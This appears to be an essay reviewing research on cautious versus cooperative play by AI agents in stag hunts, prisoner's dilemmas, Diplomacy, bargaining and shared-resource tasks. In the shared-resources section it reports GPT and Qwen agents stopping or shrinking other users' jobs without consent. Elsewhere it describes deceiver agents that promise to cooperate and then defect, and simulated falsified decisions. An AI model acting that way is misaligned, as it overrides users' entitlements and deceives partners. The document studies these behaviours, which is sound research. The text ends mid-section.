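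Agents can also avoid this loss by learning to recognise bad partners. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) trains teams whose members don't know whether a teammate is hostile and act on their beliefs about it. In a toy game, a foraging game and a combat game, these teams scored close to the most they could have achieved when an adversary controlled one member. When there was no adversary, they did about as well as teams trained without one. In the earlier example, that would be like earning close to 10 with the helper and 1 with the saboteur.

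A third approach is to make the agent only moderately cautious. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, have the agent imagine an adversary that can change its partner's behaviour but pays a price for every departure from it. If q is how the partner normally behaves, the agent values a policy at

min_p [average payoff if the partner plays p + (1/τ) × KL(p, q)]

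where KL(p, q) measures how far p is from q, and τ sets the degree of caution. When τ is close to 0, changes are so expensive that the agent simply maximises its average. When τ is very large, changes are almost free and the agent uses worst-case play.

If the agent is 90% confident that its partner is the helper from the earlier example, it prefers the bold policy until τ reaches about 0.9. At 99% confidence, it does so until τ reaches about 1.6. Unlike a worst-case player, this agent becomes bolder as the evidence for a helpful partner gets stronger.

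Moderate caution can even raise both players' payoffs. In an example from Qu and colleagues, two robots push an object together. Each robot's payoff falls if their combined force misses a target, and also falls with its own effort. Without caution, each supplies a third of the target force, so they fall short. Cautious robots push harder in case the other slacks, each supplying 1/(3 − s) of the target, where s rises with caution. Their payoffs are highest at s = 0.5, when each supplies 40%. Above about s = 0.86, they push so hard that both are worse off than with no caution.

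Qu and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. In a simplified Overcooked game where moving cost a little, one ordinary agent in each pair always ended up working while the other stood by. Two agents that had both learned to stand by achieved little together. Cautious agents shared the work, scored higher in training and did just as well with unfamiliar partners. In a chasing game, cautious agents scored slightly lower with their training partners but much higher with new ones. The gains also appeared in a small test in which pairs of language models solved maths problems together. However, Qu and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary training, not with methods such as ROTATE that also prepare agents for new partners.

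### Caution or lack of skill?

An agent that scores badly with a cooperative partner may be giving up points to keep its worst-case guarantee, or it may just not have learned to cooperate. Telling these apart requires three scores with that partner: the best possible, the best a policy can get while keeping the guarantee, and the agent's own.

Villin and colleagues' three-round prisoner's dilemma is small enough to calculate these losses. Against tit-for-tat, the best policy cooperates twice and then defects, earning 4 + 4 + 5 = 13. An agent that wants to guarantee itself at least 3 has to defect in the first round. If its partner cooperates in that round, the agent has already earned 5 and can play the remaining rounds freely. Its best continuation against tit-for-tat is to cooperate and then defect, for a total of 5 + 0 + 5 = 10. An agent that defects every time earns 7, which is 6 less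 than the best policy. Of that loss, 3 comes from the guarantee and 3 from lack of skill.

Few studies separate the points an agent loses to caution from those it loses to lack of skill. In the larger games, researchers estimate the best possible score by training a separate agent for each partner, but they don't estimate the best score an agent could get while keeping its worst-case guarantee. So it isn't clear how much a more skilful cautious agent would have narrowed the 70-point gap in foraging. The failure to learn from saboteurs suggests that such an agent could have narrowed it a lot.

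Most of these games also give both players the same reward, so any loss falls equally on both. They can't show whether a cautious agent shifts its losses onto its partner, as it does in the stag hunt.

### Equilibrium play in Diplomacy

Earlier work on the board game Diplomacy shows what happens when an agent learns a strategy that would be safe between two players and then uses it among seven. The players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them at the same time. An attack often needs support from another player's unit, and in the "no-press" version the players can't talk. A player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts, so seven equal players get 14.3% each.

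Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, entirely through self-play. On each turn, DORA calculated an approximate equilibrium and played its part of it. In a two-player version of the game, where this method is meant to find a maximin strategy, DORA scored a luck-adjusted 78% against top human players over 26 games.

In the seven-player game, a single DORA playing six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from records of human games, scored 11.0%. A single SearchBot playing six DORAs scored only 1.1%. When the researchers trained a second version of DORA from a different random starting point, one copy of either version scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other. Each version had apparently learned its own conventions about whom to support and where to attack, and an order to support an attack is useless unless it matches the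 attack exactly.

Diplomacy is zero-sum in that the scores always add up to 100%, but the minimax theorem covers only two-player games. A simpler game shows what goes wrong with three players. Each player names one of the others. If two name each other, they split $1 and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, all three get a third of a dollar.

- Two players can gain together at the third's expense, so one player's gain is no longer every other player's loss.
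- The security level is zero, because the other two can always name each other.
- Any pair naming each other is an equilibrium, so a player gets 50 cents in some equilibria and nothing in others.
- If each player follows a different equilibrium, with A naming B, B naming C and C naming A, each gets a third of a dollar. Any of them could have had 50 cents by naming the player who named them.

In Diplomacy too, an equilibrium strategy may be a good reply only to players who follow the same equilibrium.

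Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then trained an agent, Diplodocus, to stay closer to human play. Diplodocus also learned from self-play, but was penalized for moves that a model of human players would be unlikely to make. It modeled the other players as varying in how closely they followed human habits, and it followed those habits only loosely itself.

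DORA and two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, and each agent played 50 games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 players who completed at least five games. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third. An agent trained as the best reply to a model of human play averaged 23%, but 50 games each were too few to distinguish it from Diplodocus.

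DORA did so well in the two-player game that a lack of playing strength doesn't easily explain its result. Starting from human play wasn't enough either. In a separate test against a mixed group of agents, an agent that began with human games and then trained freely against itself averaged 15%, while the better version of Diplodocus averaged 29%. Bakhtin and colleagues found that agents without the penalty drifted further from human play as training went on.

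## Do language-model agents lose surplus by playing safe?

Language models learn from human writing, so they start with the knowledge of human habits that the self-taught Diplomacy agents lacked. Companies now use them as agents that book, buy and share computing power for different people. These agents often miss gains they could have made together. Caution clearly contributes to the loss in a few experiments, but in most, greed, stubbornness or a failure to spread out explains it better.

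### Telling caution from greed

An agent may defect in the prisoner's dilemma to protect itself from a partner's defection or to gain the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator, so defection alone doesn't reveal its motive. Other games, such as chicken, separate the two motives. A cautious driver yields, while a greedy driver who expects the other to yield goes straight.

| Game | Worst-case play | Selfish play with a willing partner | Play for the best joint outcome |
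|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag hunt | Work alone | Join | Join |
| Chicken | Yield | Go straight | Yield |
| Battle of the sexes | Partner's favourite two times in three | Own favourite | Match the partner |

No single game tells all three apart, so a convincing experiment has to test the same model on several.

Even in the stag hunt, working alone can be sensible, and how much an agent must trust the others before joining varies a lot between experiments. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, mostly report on groups of five agents in which three had to join. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, required all four agents to join. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) has two agents that each either pay for a query or work locally, and *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM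 Systems via Information Networks* (2026) has ten agents that must all join. The last column gives how likely each of the other agents must be to join, deciding independently, for joining to have the higher expected payoff.

| Experiment | Must join | Payoff if enough join | Safe payoff | Payoff for joining in vain | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 3 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 39% |
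| El Mir and colleagues | 4 of 4 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 67% |
| *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* | 2 of 2 | 0.55 | 0.35, or 0.50 if the other joins | −0.10 | 90% |
| *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* | 10 of 10 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 94% |

In the ten-agent game, an agent that is 90% sure each partner will join should still work alone. All nine partners would join only 39% of the time, so joining would earn 7.7 on average, compared with 12 for working alone.

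One way to avoid this problem is to fix the partners' behaviour and calculate the best reply exactly, as in the collective-risk game of *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026). A simpler check is to give the agent new evidence about its partner, because an agent that uses forecasts will respond to it, unlike a strict worst-case player.

### Fifteen models in the stag hunt

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,535 short stories about risks from AI. Each story has the payoffs of a small game, such as a prisoner's dilemma in which two defence ministers must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The model read the story from each side in turn and recommended an action, so its two answers show how two copies of it would fare together. The stories included 317 stag hunts.

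The researchers report how often both sides joined and how often the pair reached either equilibrium. The "only one joins" and "neither joins" columns below come from subtraction using those rates, and "only one joins" includes a few unreadable answers. All figures are percentages of scenarios.

| Model | Stag hunt: both join | Only one joins | Neither joins | Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperate | Chicken: both yield |
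|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70 | 11 | 19 | 98 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 27 | 42 | 59 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | 33 | 36 | 9 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85 | 12 | 3 | 18 | 95 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20 | 31 | 49 | 2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26 | 44 | 30 | 8 | 93 |
| Average of all 15 | 57 | 24 | 19 | 47 | 77 |

Payoffs differ between scenarios, but with those of the two agents' joint task, the average pair would lose 43% of the surplus from cooperating. In 24% of the scenarios, one copy worked alone while the other joined, which leaves the joiner with most of the loss.

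Some of these models are not cautious. Gemini 3 Flash joined in most stag hunts but rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so its defections look selfish. Claude 4.5 Opus chose to work alone in about a quarter of its stag hunt decisions, but it cooperated in nearly every prisoner's dilemma, where a partner could exploit it and a worst-case player would have defected.

DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro come closest to worst-case play. They mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly yielded in chicken, and worked alone in about half of their stag hunt decisions. A strict worst-case player would have worked alone every time, so even these two were probably responding to the payoffs or the story. Grok 4.1 Fast worked alone more often than either, but caution can't explain its play in chicken, where it went straight often enough that both sides yielded in only 40% of scenarios.

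Claude 4.5 Opus played less cautiously when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed the models only the payoffs. Two copies of it both joined in 90% of stag hunts and both stayed out in 2%, and they never both cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. Without the stories, then, the model played like a selfish player who trusts its partner to act in its own interest, and something in the stories had made it more careful. Three other models stayed cautious even without the stories. Both players stayed out in 32% of these stag hunts for GPT-5.2, 36% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 37% for Grok 4.1 Fast. All three models mostly yielded in chicken, and none reached mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

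The results for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, show the risk of inferring a strategy from one game. With bare payoffs, two copies of the model both worked alone in 99% of stag hunts and always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, as worst-case players would. But they also failed all 28 control games, in which the same action was best for both players whatever the other did. The model was probably choosing by an action's label or place in the list.

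Two copies of one model are equally cautious, but deployed agents will often meet other models. Cobben and colleagues paired each model's answers with those of the other 14. Success in the stag hunt was about 7 percentage points lower on average than when each model played with its copy. It fell by 22 points for Gemini 3 Flash, which is usually willing to join the hunt, and rose by 11 for DeepSeek V3.2, whose new partners were more willing than its copy. Across all the games, the better a model did with its copy, the more it lost with other partners.

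These results come from models advising someone else about a dramatic story. The same models might be more or less careful with a user's actual money or time.

### Stubbornness that looks like caution

In the battle of the sexes, the models in *GT-HarmBench* matched in only 47% of scenarios, but not because they played safe. Cobben and colleagues explain that two copies of the same model tend to insist on their own favourites, and pairing different models raised the success rate by 6 points. A worst-case player would choose its partner's favourite more often than its own. The success rate alone would still be consistent with caution, because two worst-case players would match 44% of the time if each received 2 for its own favourite and 1 for its partner's.

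Older models did the same over many rounds. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025), GPT-4 mostly kept choosing the option it preferred. People who play this game repeatedly tend to take turns, but GPT-4 did badly with a partner programmed to alternate. With payoffs of 2 and 1, an agent that always insists on its preferred option averages 1 a round with such a partner, and the partner averages 0.5. If they took turns, each would average 1.5, so the agent loses a third of what it could have earned and its partner loses two thirds.

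Some models play more stubbornly than others. By the end of the repeated games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 agents coordinated almost perfectly, GPT-4o agents coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B agents mostly failed to coordinate.

The clearest sign that models use forecasts comes from the game of chicken. Cobben and colleagues added a message to each side's story in which the other side said it would cooperate, which in chicken means yielding. Mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26%, and to 38% when the story described a binding contract instead of a message. A worst-case player would have ignored the promise and yielded. These models had been yielding because the other side's move was uncertain, and many went straight once the other side had committed to yield.

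### Defection without fear

Models differ widely in how often they cooperate in ordinary dilemmas. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Newer models were not reliably more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a few generations.

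Mutual cooperation in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points a round and mutual defection gives 1, so two copies of a model that always defects lose two thirds of the points they could earn. Fear is a poor explanation for GPT-5 Nano's defection, because in the bare-payoff stag hunts, two copies of it both joined about half the time and both stayed out in only 7% of games.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds of a ten-round game, then always defected in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. A worst-case player would have defected from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 57% of their final rounds, which left them open to exploitation. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) found a similar willingness to cooperate in a tournament against 240 classical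 strategies, where model-based agents started by cooperating, retaliated against defection and then forgave it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), even early models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were surprisingly cooperative over 100 rounds.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, with each decision sampled ten times. In a single prisoner's dilemma, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest. Yet the five models also tested in the stag hunt mostly joined the hunt without knowing anything about their partner. A fearful agent would not have cooperated in either game. In chicken, most of these five models yielded 90% of the time, which is the rate in the game's mixed equilibrium, whereas a worst-case player would always yield.

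The traveller's dilemma results are harder to interpret because the safe claim is also the equilibrium, so a model could choose it out of caution or through equilibrium reasoning. In Kundu and colleagues' version, players claimed a number from 2 to 5, and GPT-5.4 mini made the safe claim of 2 between 50% and 70% of the time. Two players who both claim 2 each get 60% less than if they had both claimed 5. Kundu and colleagues take the model's claims above 2 as a sign that it was trying to undercut its partner instead of playing the equilibrium.

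Public goods games share this weakness. In the version that Kundu and colleagues used, each of three players could put 1 unit into a pot, which grew by half and was split equally. A contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own unit, so keeping it is both the safe choice and the selfish one. If nobody contributes, each player ends up with 1 instead of the 1.5 they would get if everyone did. Cobben and colleagues cite 2025 work by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who found that language models systematically free-ride in games like this. Free-riding loses surplus, but we can't tell from these games whether caution or selfishness caused the loss.

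More reasoning does not always reduce cooperation. Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of reasoning effort and told it how similar its partner's decisions were to its own. At every level, the model defected when similarity was low and cooperated when similarity was high. More reasoning mainly made this switch sharper.

### What agents know about their partners

That similarity score tests whether evidence about the partner changes an agent's choice, and for most models it did. Six of the nine models defected in the prisoner's dilemma at 0% similarity and cooperated at 100%, switching fully somewhere between 60% and 80%. In the stag hunt, the score mattered mostly when it was low, because a dissimilar partner gave the models a reason to stay out. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most easily deterred. At any score below 80%, it joined less often than when given no score, though it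 never joined less than half the time.

Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected to reach the same conclusion, not on whether they shared a model. The prompt's wording also affects cooperation. When the prompt described the same score as a percentage of difference, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether in the prisoner's dilemma, and Gemma 4 cooperated only at 0% difference.

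The gains from this information can be large. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent received 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Pairs whose similarity scores were based on their answers to moral dilemmas earned about 1.73 each, losing only about a quarter of the surplus. Pairs scored on a hard academic exam, on which their answers differed widely, earned 1.02 each and lost nearly all of it.

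Hidden information can make agents cautious even when all of them are friendly. El Mir and colleagues had four models from 2024 play five rounds of their stag hunt, in which each gets 10 if all four join and a safe 3 otherwise. Before each round, every agent sent one word to the others. In earlier work on this game, such messages had raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. The researchers then limited which messages each agent could see, and told the agents about the limit in some games but not in others.

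| Who sees whose message | All four join, agents know the limit | Average payoff | All four join, agents do not know | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | 70% | 7.6 | 100% | 10 |
| Each sees two neighbours | 5% | 2.4 | 100% | 10 |
| Most see only a central agent | 0% | 2.3 | 80% | 8.4 |

No agent in these games was hostile. When agents knew that they could see only their neighbours' messages, they gave up more than three quarters of the available payoff. They averaged less than the 3 that working alone guarantees, because some still joined in vain. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the warning made agents suspicious of players they couldn't see. This result looks more like surplus lost to caution than any other here, but the second set of prompts also left out the number of players, so those agents may not have realised that anyone was missing. The effect also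 varied by model. Llama and Qwen still joined in 67% and 59% of their decisions in the neighbours-only game, while Mixtral and DeepSeek joined in fewer than one in ten.

By contrast, adding a line in which a respected mediator privately recommended the cooperative action raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points across six models in *GT-HarmBench*. Because the line named the right answer, some models may have just been following instructions, but a strict worst-case player would have ignored the mediator.

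### Agents that trust too readily

In the same experiments, some agents would have done better by playing safe. El Mir and colleagues replaced one of the four agents with a deceiver that always announced it would join and never did, which made success impossible. The honest agents chose to join 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second, and between 27% and 43% in each round after that. They averaged 1.5 a round, half of what they would have earned by working alone.

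The models split into two types. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped joining for good after the first betrayal and earned 2.42 a round, while Qwen and Llama kept trying and earned 0.45. El Mir and colleagues describe these types as stable across group sizes, but GPT-4o stopped joining for good in all 27 of its trials in groups of four and in only 10 of 27 in larger groups.

An agent in this game risks little by trying to cooperate once. An agent that joins in the first round, and works alone after that if anyone stays out, earns 12 over five rounds in a group with a deceiver, compared with 15 from working alone throughout. If everyone joins every time, it earns 50. It risks 3 to gain 35, so the attempt raises its expected earnings if the chance of a fully cooperative group is above about 8%. The larger losses came from continuing to join after someone had stayed out.

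Liu and colleagues studied a subtler kind of deception with seven models. Their simulator reversed the decisions of some agents in each group, so that an agent that had decided to join appeared to stay out, and had the model write a matching excuse. The other agents saw only the altered decision, and payoffs depended on it. As the number of altered agents in a group of five rose from one to four, the share of rounds in which enough agents joined fell from 97% to 12%. Under the agents' original decisions, enough would still have joined in 78% of rounds.

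At a 12% success rate, joining earns about 0.5 a round and working alone earns 2. Honest agents became more careful only gradually, but these games lasted at most four rounds, which gave them little time to learn. Simple rules that estimate the chance of success from the visible reports predicted many of the agents' decisions. This again suggests that the agents act on forecasts, which makes them vulnerable to false evidence in a way that worst-case play would not.

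Exploiters could also take advantage of fake similarity. Kundu and colleagues told models that a similarity score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more when the score was high.

### Bargaining

Tough negotiating, such as holding out for more and walking away, is often the opposite of worst-case play. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so that player's safe choice is to accept any positive offer.

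In the Nash demand game, two players each name a share of a pot. If the shares add up to at most 100%, each player gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. The other player could always demand everything, so the guaranteed payoff from any positive demand is zero. Considering the worst case therefore doesn't help a player choose what to demand.

Affonso's figures suggest that some models hedge. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in ultimatum games, close to the human average of 40%, and demanded only 32% to 41% in Nash demand games. OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more. Two players who each demand 32% leave 36% of the pot unclaimed, and two who each demand 41% leave 18%.

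Asking for less than half can protect an agent against partners that ask for more. An agent that asks for 41% still gets a deal with a partner that wants 59%. If no partner asks for more than 59%, asking for 41% earns at least as much on average as asking for half when at least 18% of partners ask for more than half. Generosity would also produce low demands, however, and how cooperative models were in the prisoner's dilemma did not predict how much they demanded. When models played one another, their average demands fell between 32% and 51%. Two agents that each asked for 51% would get nothing, because their demands would total 102%.

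### Shared resources

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested the newest models on tasks closer to real work. It compared a team of agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator serving everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible.

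| Model | Single coordinator | Team that can exchange messages | Team that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

The teams with messages lost 70% of the available value with Opus 5 and 88% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators still lost 36% and 68%, so splitting the work among separate agents accounts for 34 and 20 percentage points of the loss.

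Playing safe for one's own user doesn't explain the lost surplus. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents took any action, and in teams of sixteen only 10% did. An agent that never acts leaves its user's jobs undone, which is close to the worst result available. GPT and Qwen agents were aggressive, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Teams serving four or eight users outperformed the coordinator once they had a team lead told to favour the most valuable jobs, so they had mainly lacked someone to set priorities.

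Agents did show a kind of caution in another setting, a fully booked clinic. Each agent had to find an urgent patient an appointment in time, which meant moving someone else's routine visit. When patients' details arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. For more than half of the patients they failed, the Opus 5 agents had booked a later day rather than move a routine visit. This protected a stranger at the expense of their own patient, whereas a worst-case player acting for the patient would have moved the visit. Telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on news from other callers and book before ending the call raised success across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

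Direct messages did not always help. Opus 5 clinic teams did better without them (81%) than with them (70%), perhaps because the teams could still read shared patient notes.

Sometimes agents would do better if they were more cautious. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and two servers to choose from. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as down. In a controlled version with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the agents never chose server A in 1,152 decisions under the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules.

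Haiku 5.5's choices don't fit strict worst-case play, although such play would also have avoided a server that might be down. When the report gave each server its own timestamp, adding 69 words that explained how A might recover, without saying whether it had, led Haiku 5.5 to choose A in 99% of decisions. A strict worst-case player would have avoided A until it had proof of recovery.

In another test, the agents had the opposite problem. Nine jobs remained for the final round, A could finish six and B two, and the agents saw a record of a successful job on A. Every Haiku 5.5 agent that had read the explanation went to A, so the group finished six jobs instead of eight, leaving a quarter of the available capacity unused.

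If each agent had known that nine jobs remained and had played for the worst case, it would have picked server A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. This guarantees a 77% chance of finishing, however crowded either server gets. Nine such agents would finish 7.4 jobs on average. The real agents each had a 67% chance, below that guarantee, because they all read the same good news and reacted in the same way.

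Ezaki and colleagues gave agents numbers with no instructions on how to use them, and kept their other information the same. When the agents in a group had different numbers instead of the same one, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread their requests across the two servers and finished more jobs.

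## Is worst-case play worth its cost as the default for a deployed agent?

An agent's default is how it acts when its user has said nothing about a partner and the agent knows little about that partner. Worst-case play is a good default for actions that could do large, permanent damage. In most other dealings, it loses more than it saves unless cooperative partners are rare. How rare they must be depends on how much worst-case play loses with a cooperative partner and how much it saves with an uncooperative one.

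### The break-even rule

Suppose the agent can either cooperate or play safe. Let G be what it loses by playing safe when the partner would have cooperated, and L what it loses by cooperating when the partner is hostile. If the partner is a cooperator with probability q, an agent that cooperates instead of playing safe gains G with probability q and loses L with probability 1 − q. Cooperating is better on average when qG > (1 − q)L, which is the same as

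q > L/(L + G)

In the stag hunt, L and G are both 1, so the agent should join if the chance of a cooperator is above 1/2. If L is nine times G, the chance has to be above 0.9.

| Game and type of cooperator | G | L | Cooperate if the chance of a cooperator is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, partner joins regardless | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Stag hunt, partner joins only if the agent does | 2 | 1 | 33% |
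| Skyrms's stag hunt, partner hunts stag regardless | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Two conventions, partner uses A | 2.67 | 1.33 | 33% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner cooperates only if the agent does | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Prisoner's dilemma over 100 rounds, partner plays tit-for-tat | 197 | 1 | 0.5% |

The table leaves out a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a partner who cooperates regardless of what the agent does. G is −1 there, so a selfish agent would defect against such partners however common they were. If it can't tell them apart from reciprocators, it does better by cooperating once reciprocators make up more than a third of all partners.

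### When nobody knows the chance

A company that puts an agent into a new market has no record of who the agent's partners will be. The oldest argument for worst-case play is that it doesn't need one. But the company only needs to know whether q is above the threshold, not its exact value. In the 100-round game, the threshold is so low that a rough guess would usually be enough.

Even an agent that knows nothing about q has an alternative to maximin. It can choose the probability p of cooperating that minimizes its largest average regret. Its average regret is pL against a hostile partner and (1 − p)G against a cooperator, and the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = G/(L + G). In the stag hunt, the agent joins half the time and its average regret is at most 0.5, compared with 1 if it always joins or always works solo. When L is 9 and G is 1, it cooperates only 10% of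 the time, and its largest average regret is 0.9. Not knowing q therefore justifies near-total caution only when L is much larger than G.

The agent can also estimate q without risk in the stag hunt, because a solo worker finds out afterwards whether its partner joined. That doesn't work if the cooperators are reciprocators, because they work solo whenever the agent does, so a cautious default produces evidence that seems to justify it. The agent can avoid this by sometimes joining and seeing what happens. If it joins 20 strangers, it loses at most 20, and if half of them reciprocate, it comes out 10 ahead.

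### Exploiters

If people know that an agent trusts strangers, they may seek it out to exploit it, and q will fall. This argument is weak in the stag hunt, where a selfish partner does best by joining the hunt if the agent joins, so it has no reason to look for trusting agents to let down. The argument is good in the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish partner does best by defecting, so an agent that always cooperated would attract defectors.

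An agent can remove the incentive to exploit it without defecting against everyone. Suppose it defects against an exploiter with probability c and mistakenly defects against an honest partner with probability f. In the prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter averages 4(1 − c) + c = 4 − 3c, and an honest partner averages 3(1 − f). Exploiters therefore do worse than honest partners when c − f is above 1/3. An agent that caught half of the exploiters and wrongly suspected one honest partner in ten would meet this condition.

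Suspicion discourages exploiters only if the agent can tell them apart from other people. An agent that suspects everyone (c = f = 1) gives defectors a payoff of 1 and cooperators a payoff of 0, so every partner has a reason to defect. Some attackers don't respond to incentives at all and want to do harm even if it hurts them too.

### Losses that end the game

The break-even rule compares averages, which can mislead when one loss is final. Suppose an agent stakes all of its user's money on each deal. An honest partner returns the money with 1% added, but one partner in a thousand keeps everything. L is 100 times G, so the threshold is about 99%, and since 99.9% of partners are honest, the rule favours dealing. But the chance of getting through 1,000 deals without meeting a thief is 37%, and over 5,000 deals it is less than 1%. The average after 1,000 deals is high because 37% of users end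 up with about 21,000 times their original money, while the other 63% end up with nothing.

A worst-case player would refuse every deal and keep what it has. If an agent instead staked half of the user's money each time, the total would grow by 0.5% with each honest deal and fall by half with each theft. After 1,000 deals, one of them with a thief, the user would have about 73 times the starting sum. The danger of ruin is therefore a reason to limit how much the agent stakes, but not in itself a reason to refuse deals.

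Some losses can't be divided or undone, though. An agent either shares a password or doesn't, and it can't take back a confidential file it has sent. Limiting such acts therefore amounts to banning them.

### Meetings that never repeat

An agent that meets a partner only once can't build trust or punish a betrayal, which seems to favour playing safe.

But the deployer faces many such gambles. Suppose its agents play 10,000 stag hunts, each with a new partner, and 70% of partners join. Joining averages 3.1 per hunt and working solo averages 2.7, so joining earns about 4,000 more in total. If the partners decide independently, the good and bad results average out even without repeat meetings, and joining is practically certain to earn more.

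The independence assumption matters a lot here because AI partners may run on the same few models, so one faulty update or successful attack could make thousands of them harmful at once. The deployer would then face a single large risk, and a limit on its total daily losses would make sense even if each deal was small.

Repetition counts against caution too, because the agent gives up G every time it plays safe with a cooperator. Suppose L is 100, G is 1 and 99.5% of partners are cooperators. Over 1,000 meetings, an agent that always cooperates loses 100 five times, for a total of 500, while an agent that always plays safe loses 1 on 995 occasions. The cautious agent loses almost twice as much but has no incidents, so a manager who reviews only incidents would probably think it was the better agent.

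### Whose losses count

A company chooses its agent's default based on what that agent earns. In the stag hunt, when one agent joins and the other works solo, the joiner loses three times as much as the solo worker, compared with both joining. Suppose 40% of partners join. The company's agent averages 2.4 by working solo and 2.2 by joining, so the company will have it work solo. This earns the company 0.2 more per meeting but lowers the payoffs of partners who join by an average of 1.2 across all meetings.

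If the company counted those partners' losses as its own, G would be 4 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall from 1/2 to 1/5. So when between a fifth and a half of partners would join, a company acting only for itself will be more cautious than is best for the two sides together.

The obvious reply is that a user's agent should look after the user, and the other side has its own agent to look after them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. They want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests.

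This reply is fair, but the loss remains. If the two sides can make binding promises, the partner can fix the problem. When 40% of partners join, a promise to pay the agent anything above 0.5 if the joint task succeeds makes joining the agent's better choice. A partner who pays 0.6 keeps 3.4, compared with the 1 it would get if the agent worked solo. Strangers who can't make such promises have to rely on the agent's default.

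### Cautious defaults on both sides

Two cautious agents in the stag hunt each earn 2, but they could each earn 4 if both joined the hunt. One company can't bring this about by changing only its own agent's default. If nine partners in ten work solo, an agent that joins averages 1.3 and one that works solo averages 2.1, so every company has a good reason to keep its default.

A developer has more power to change things, because many companies' agents run on its model. Suppose these agents make up a share m of the population and all others work solo. If the developer switches all of its agents to joining, their average payoff goes from 2 to 1 + 3m, which is higher when m is above 1/3. A single agent gains from switching only if more than half of its partners join. The developer's threshold is lower because when two of its agents meet, each gains from the other's switch.

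If the agents could recognise one another, even a small developer could make the switch by having its agents join only with their own kind. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, most models did something similar when the researchers told them how alike they and their partners were. But an impostor could try to pass as one of these agents, so this approach depends on how well an agent can check who it is dealing with.

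### A partner who is hostile some of the time

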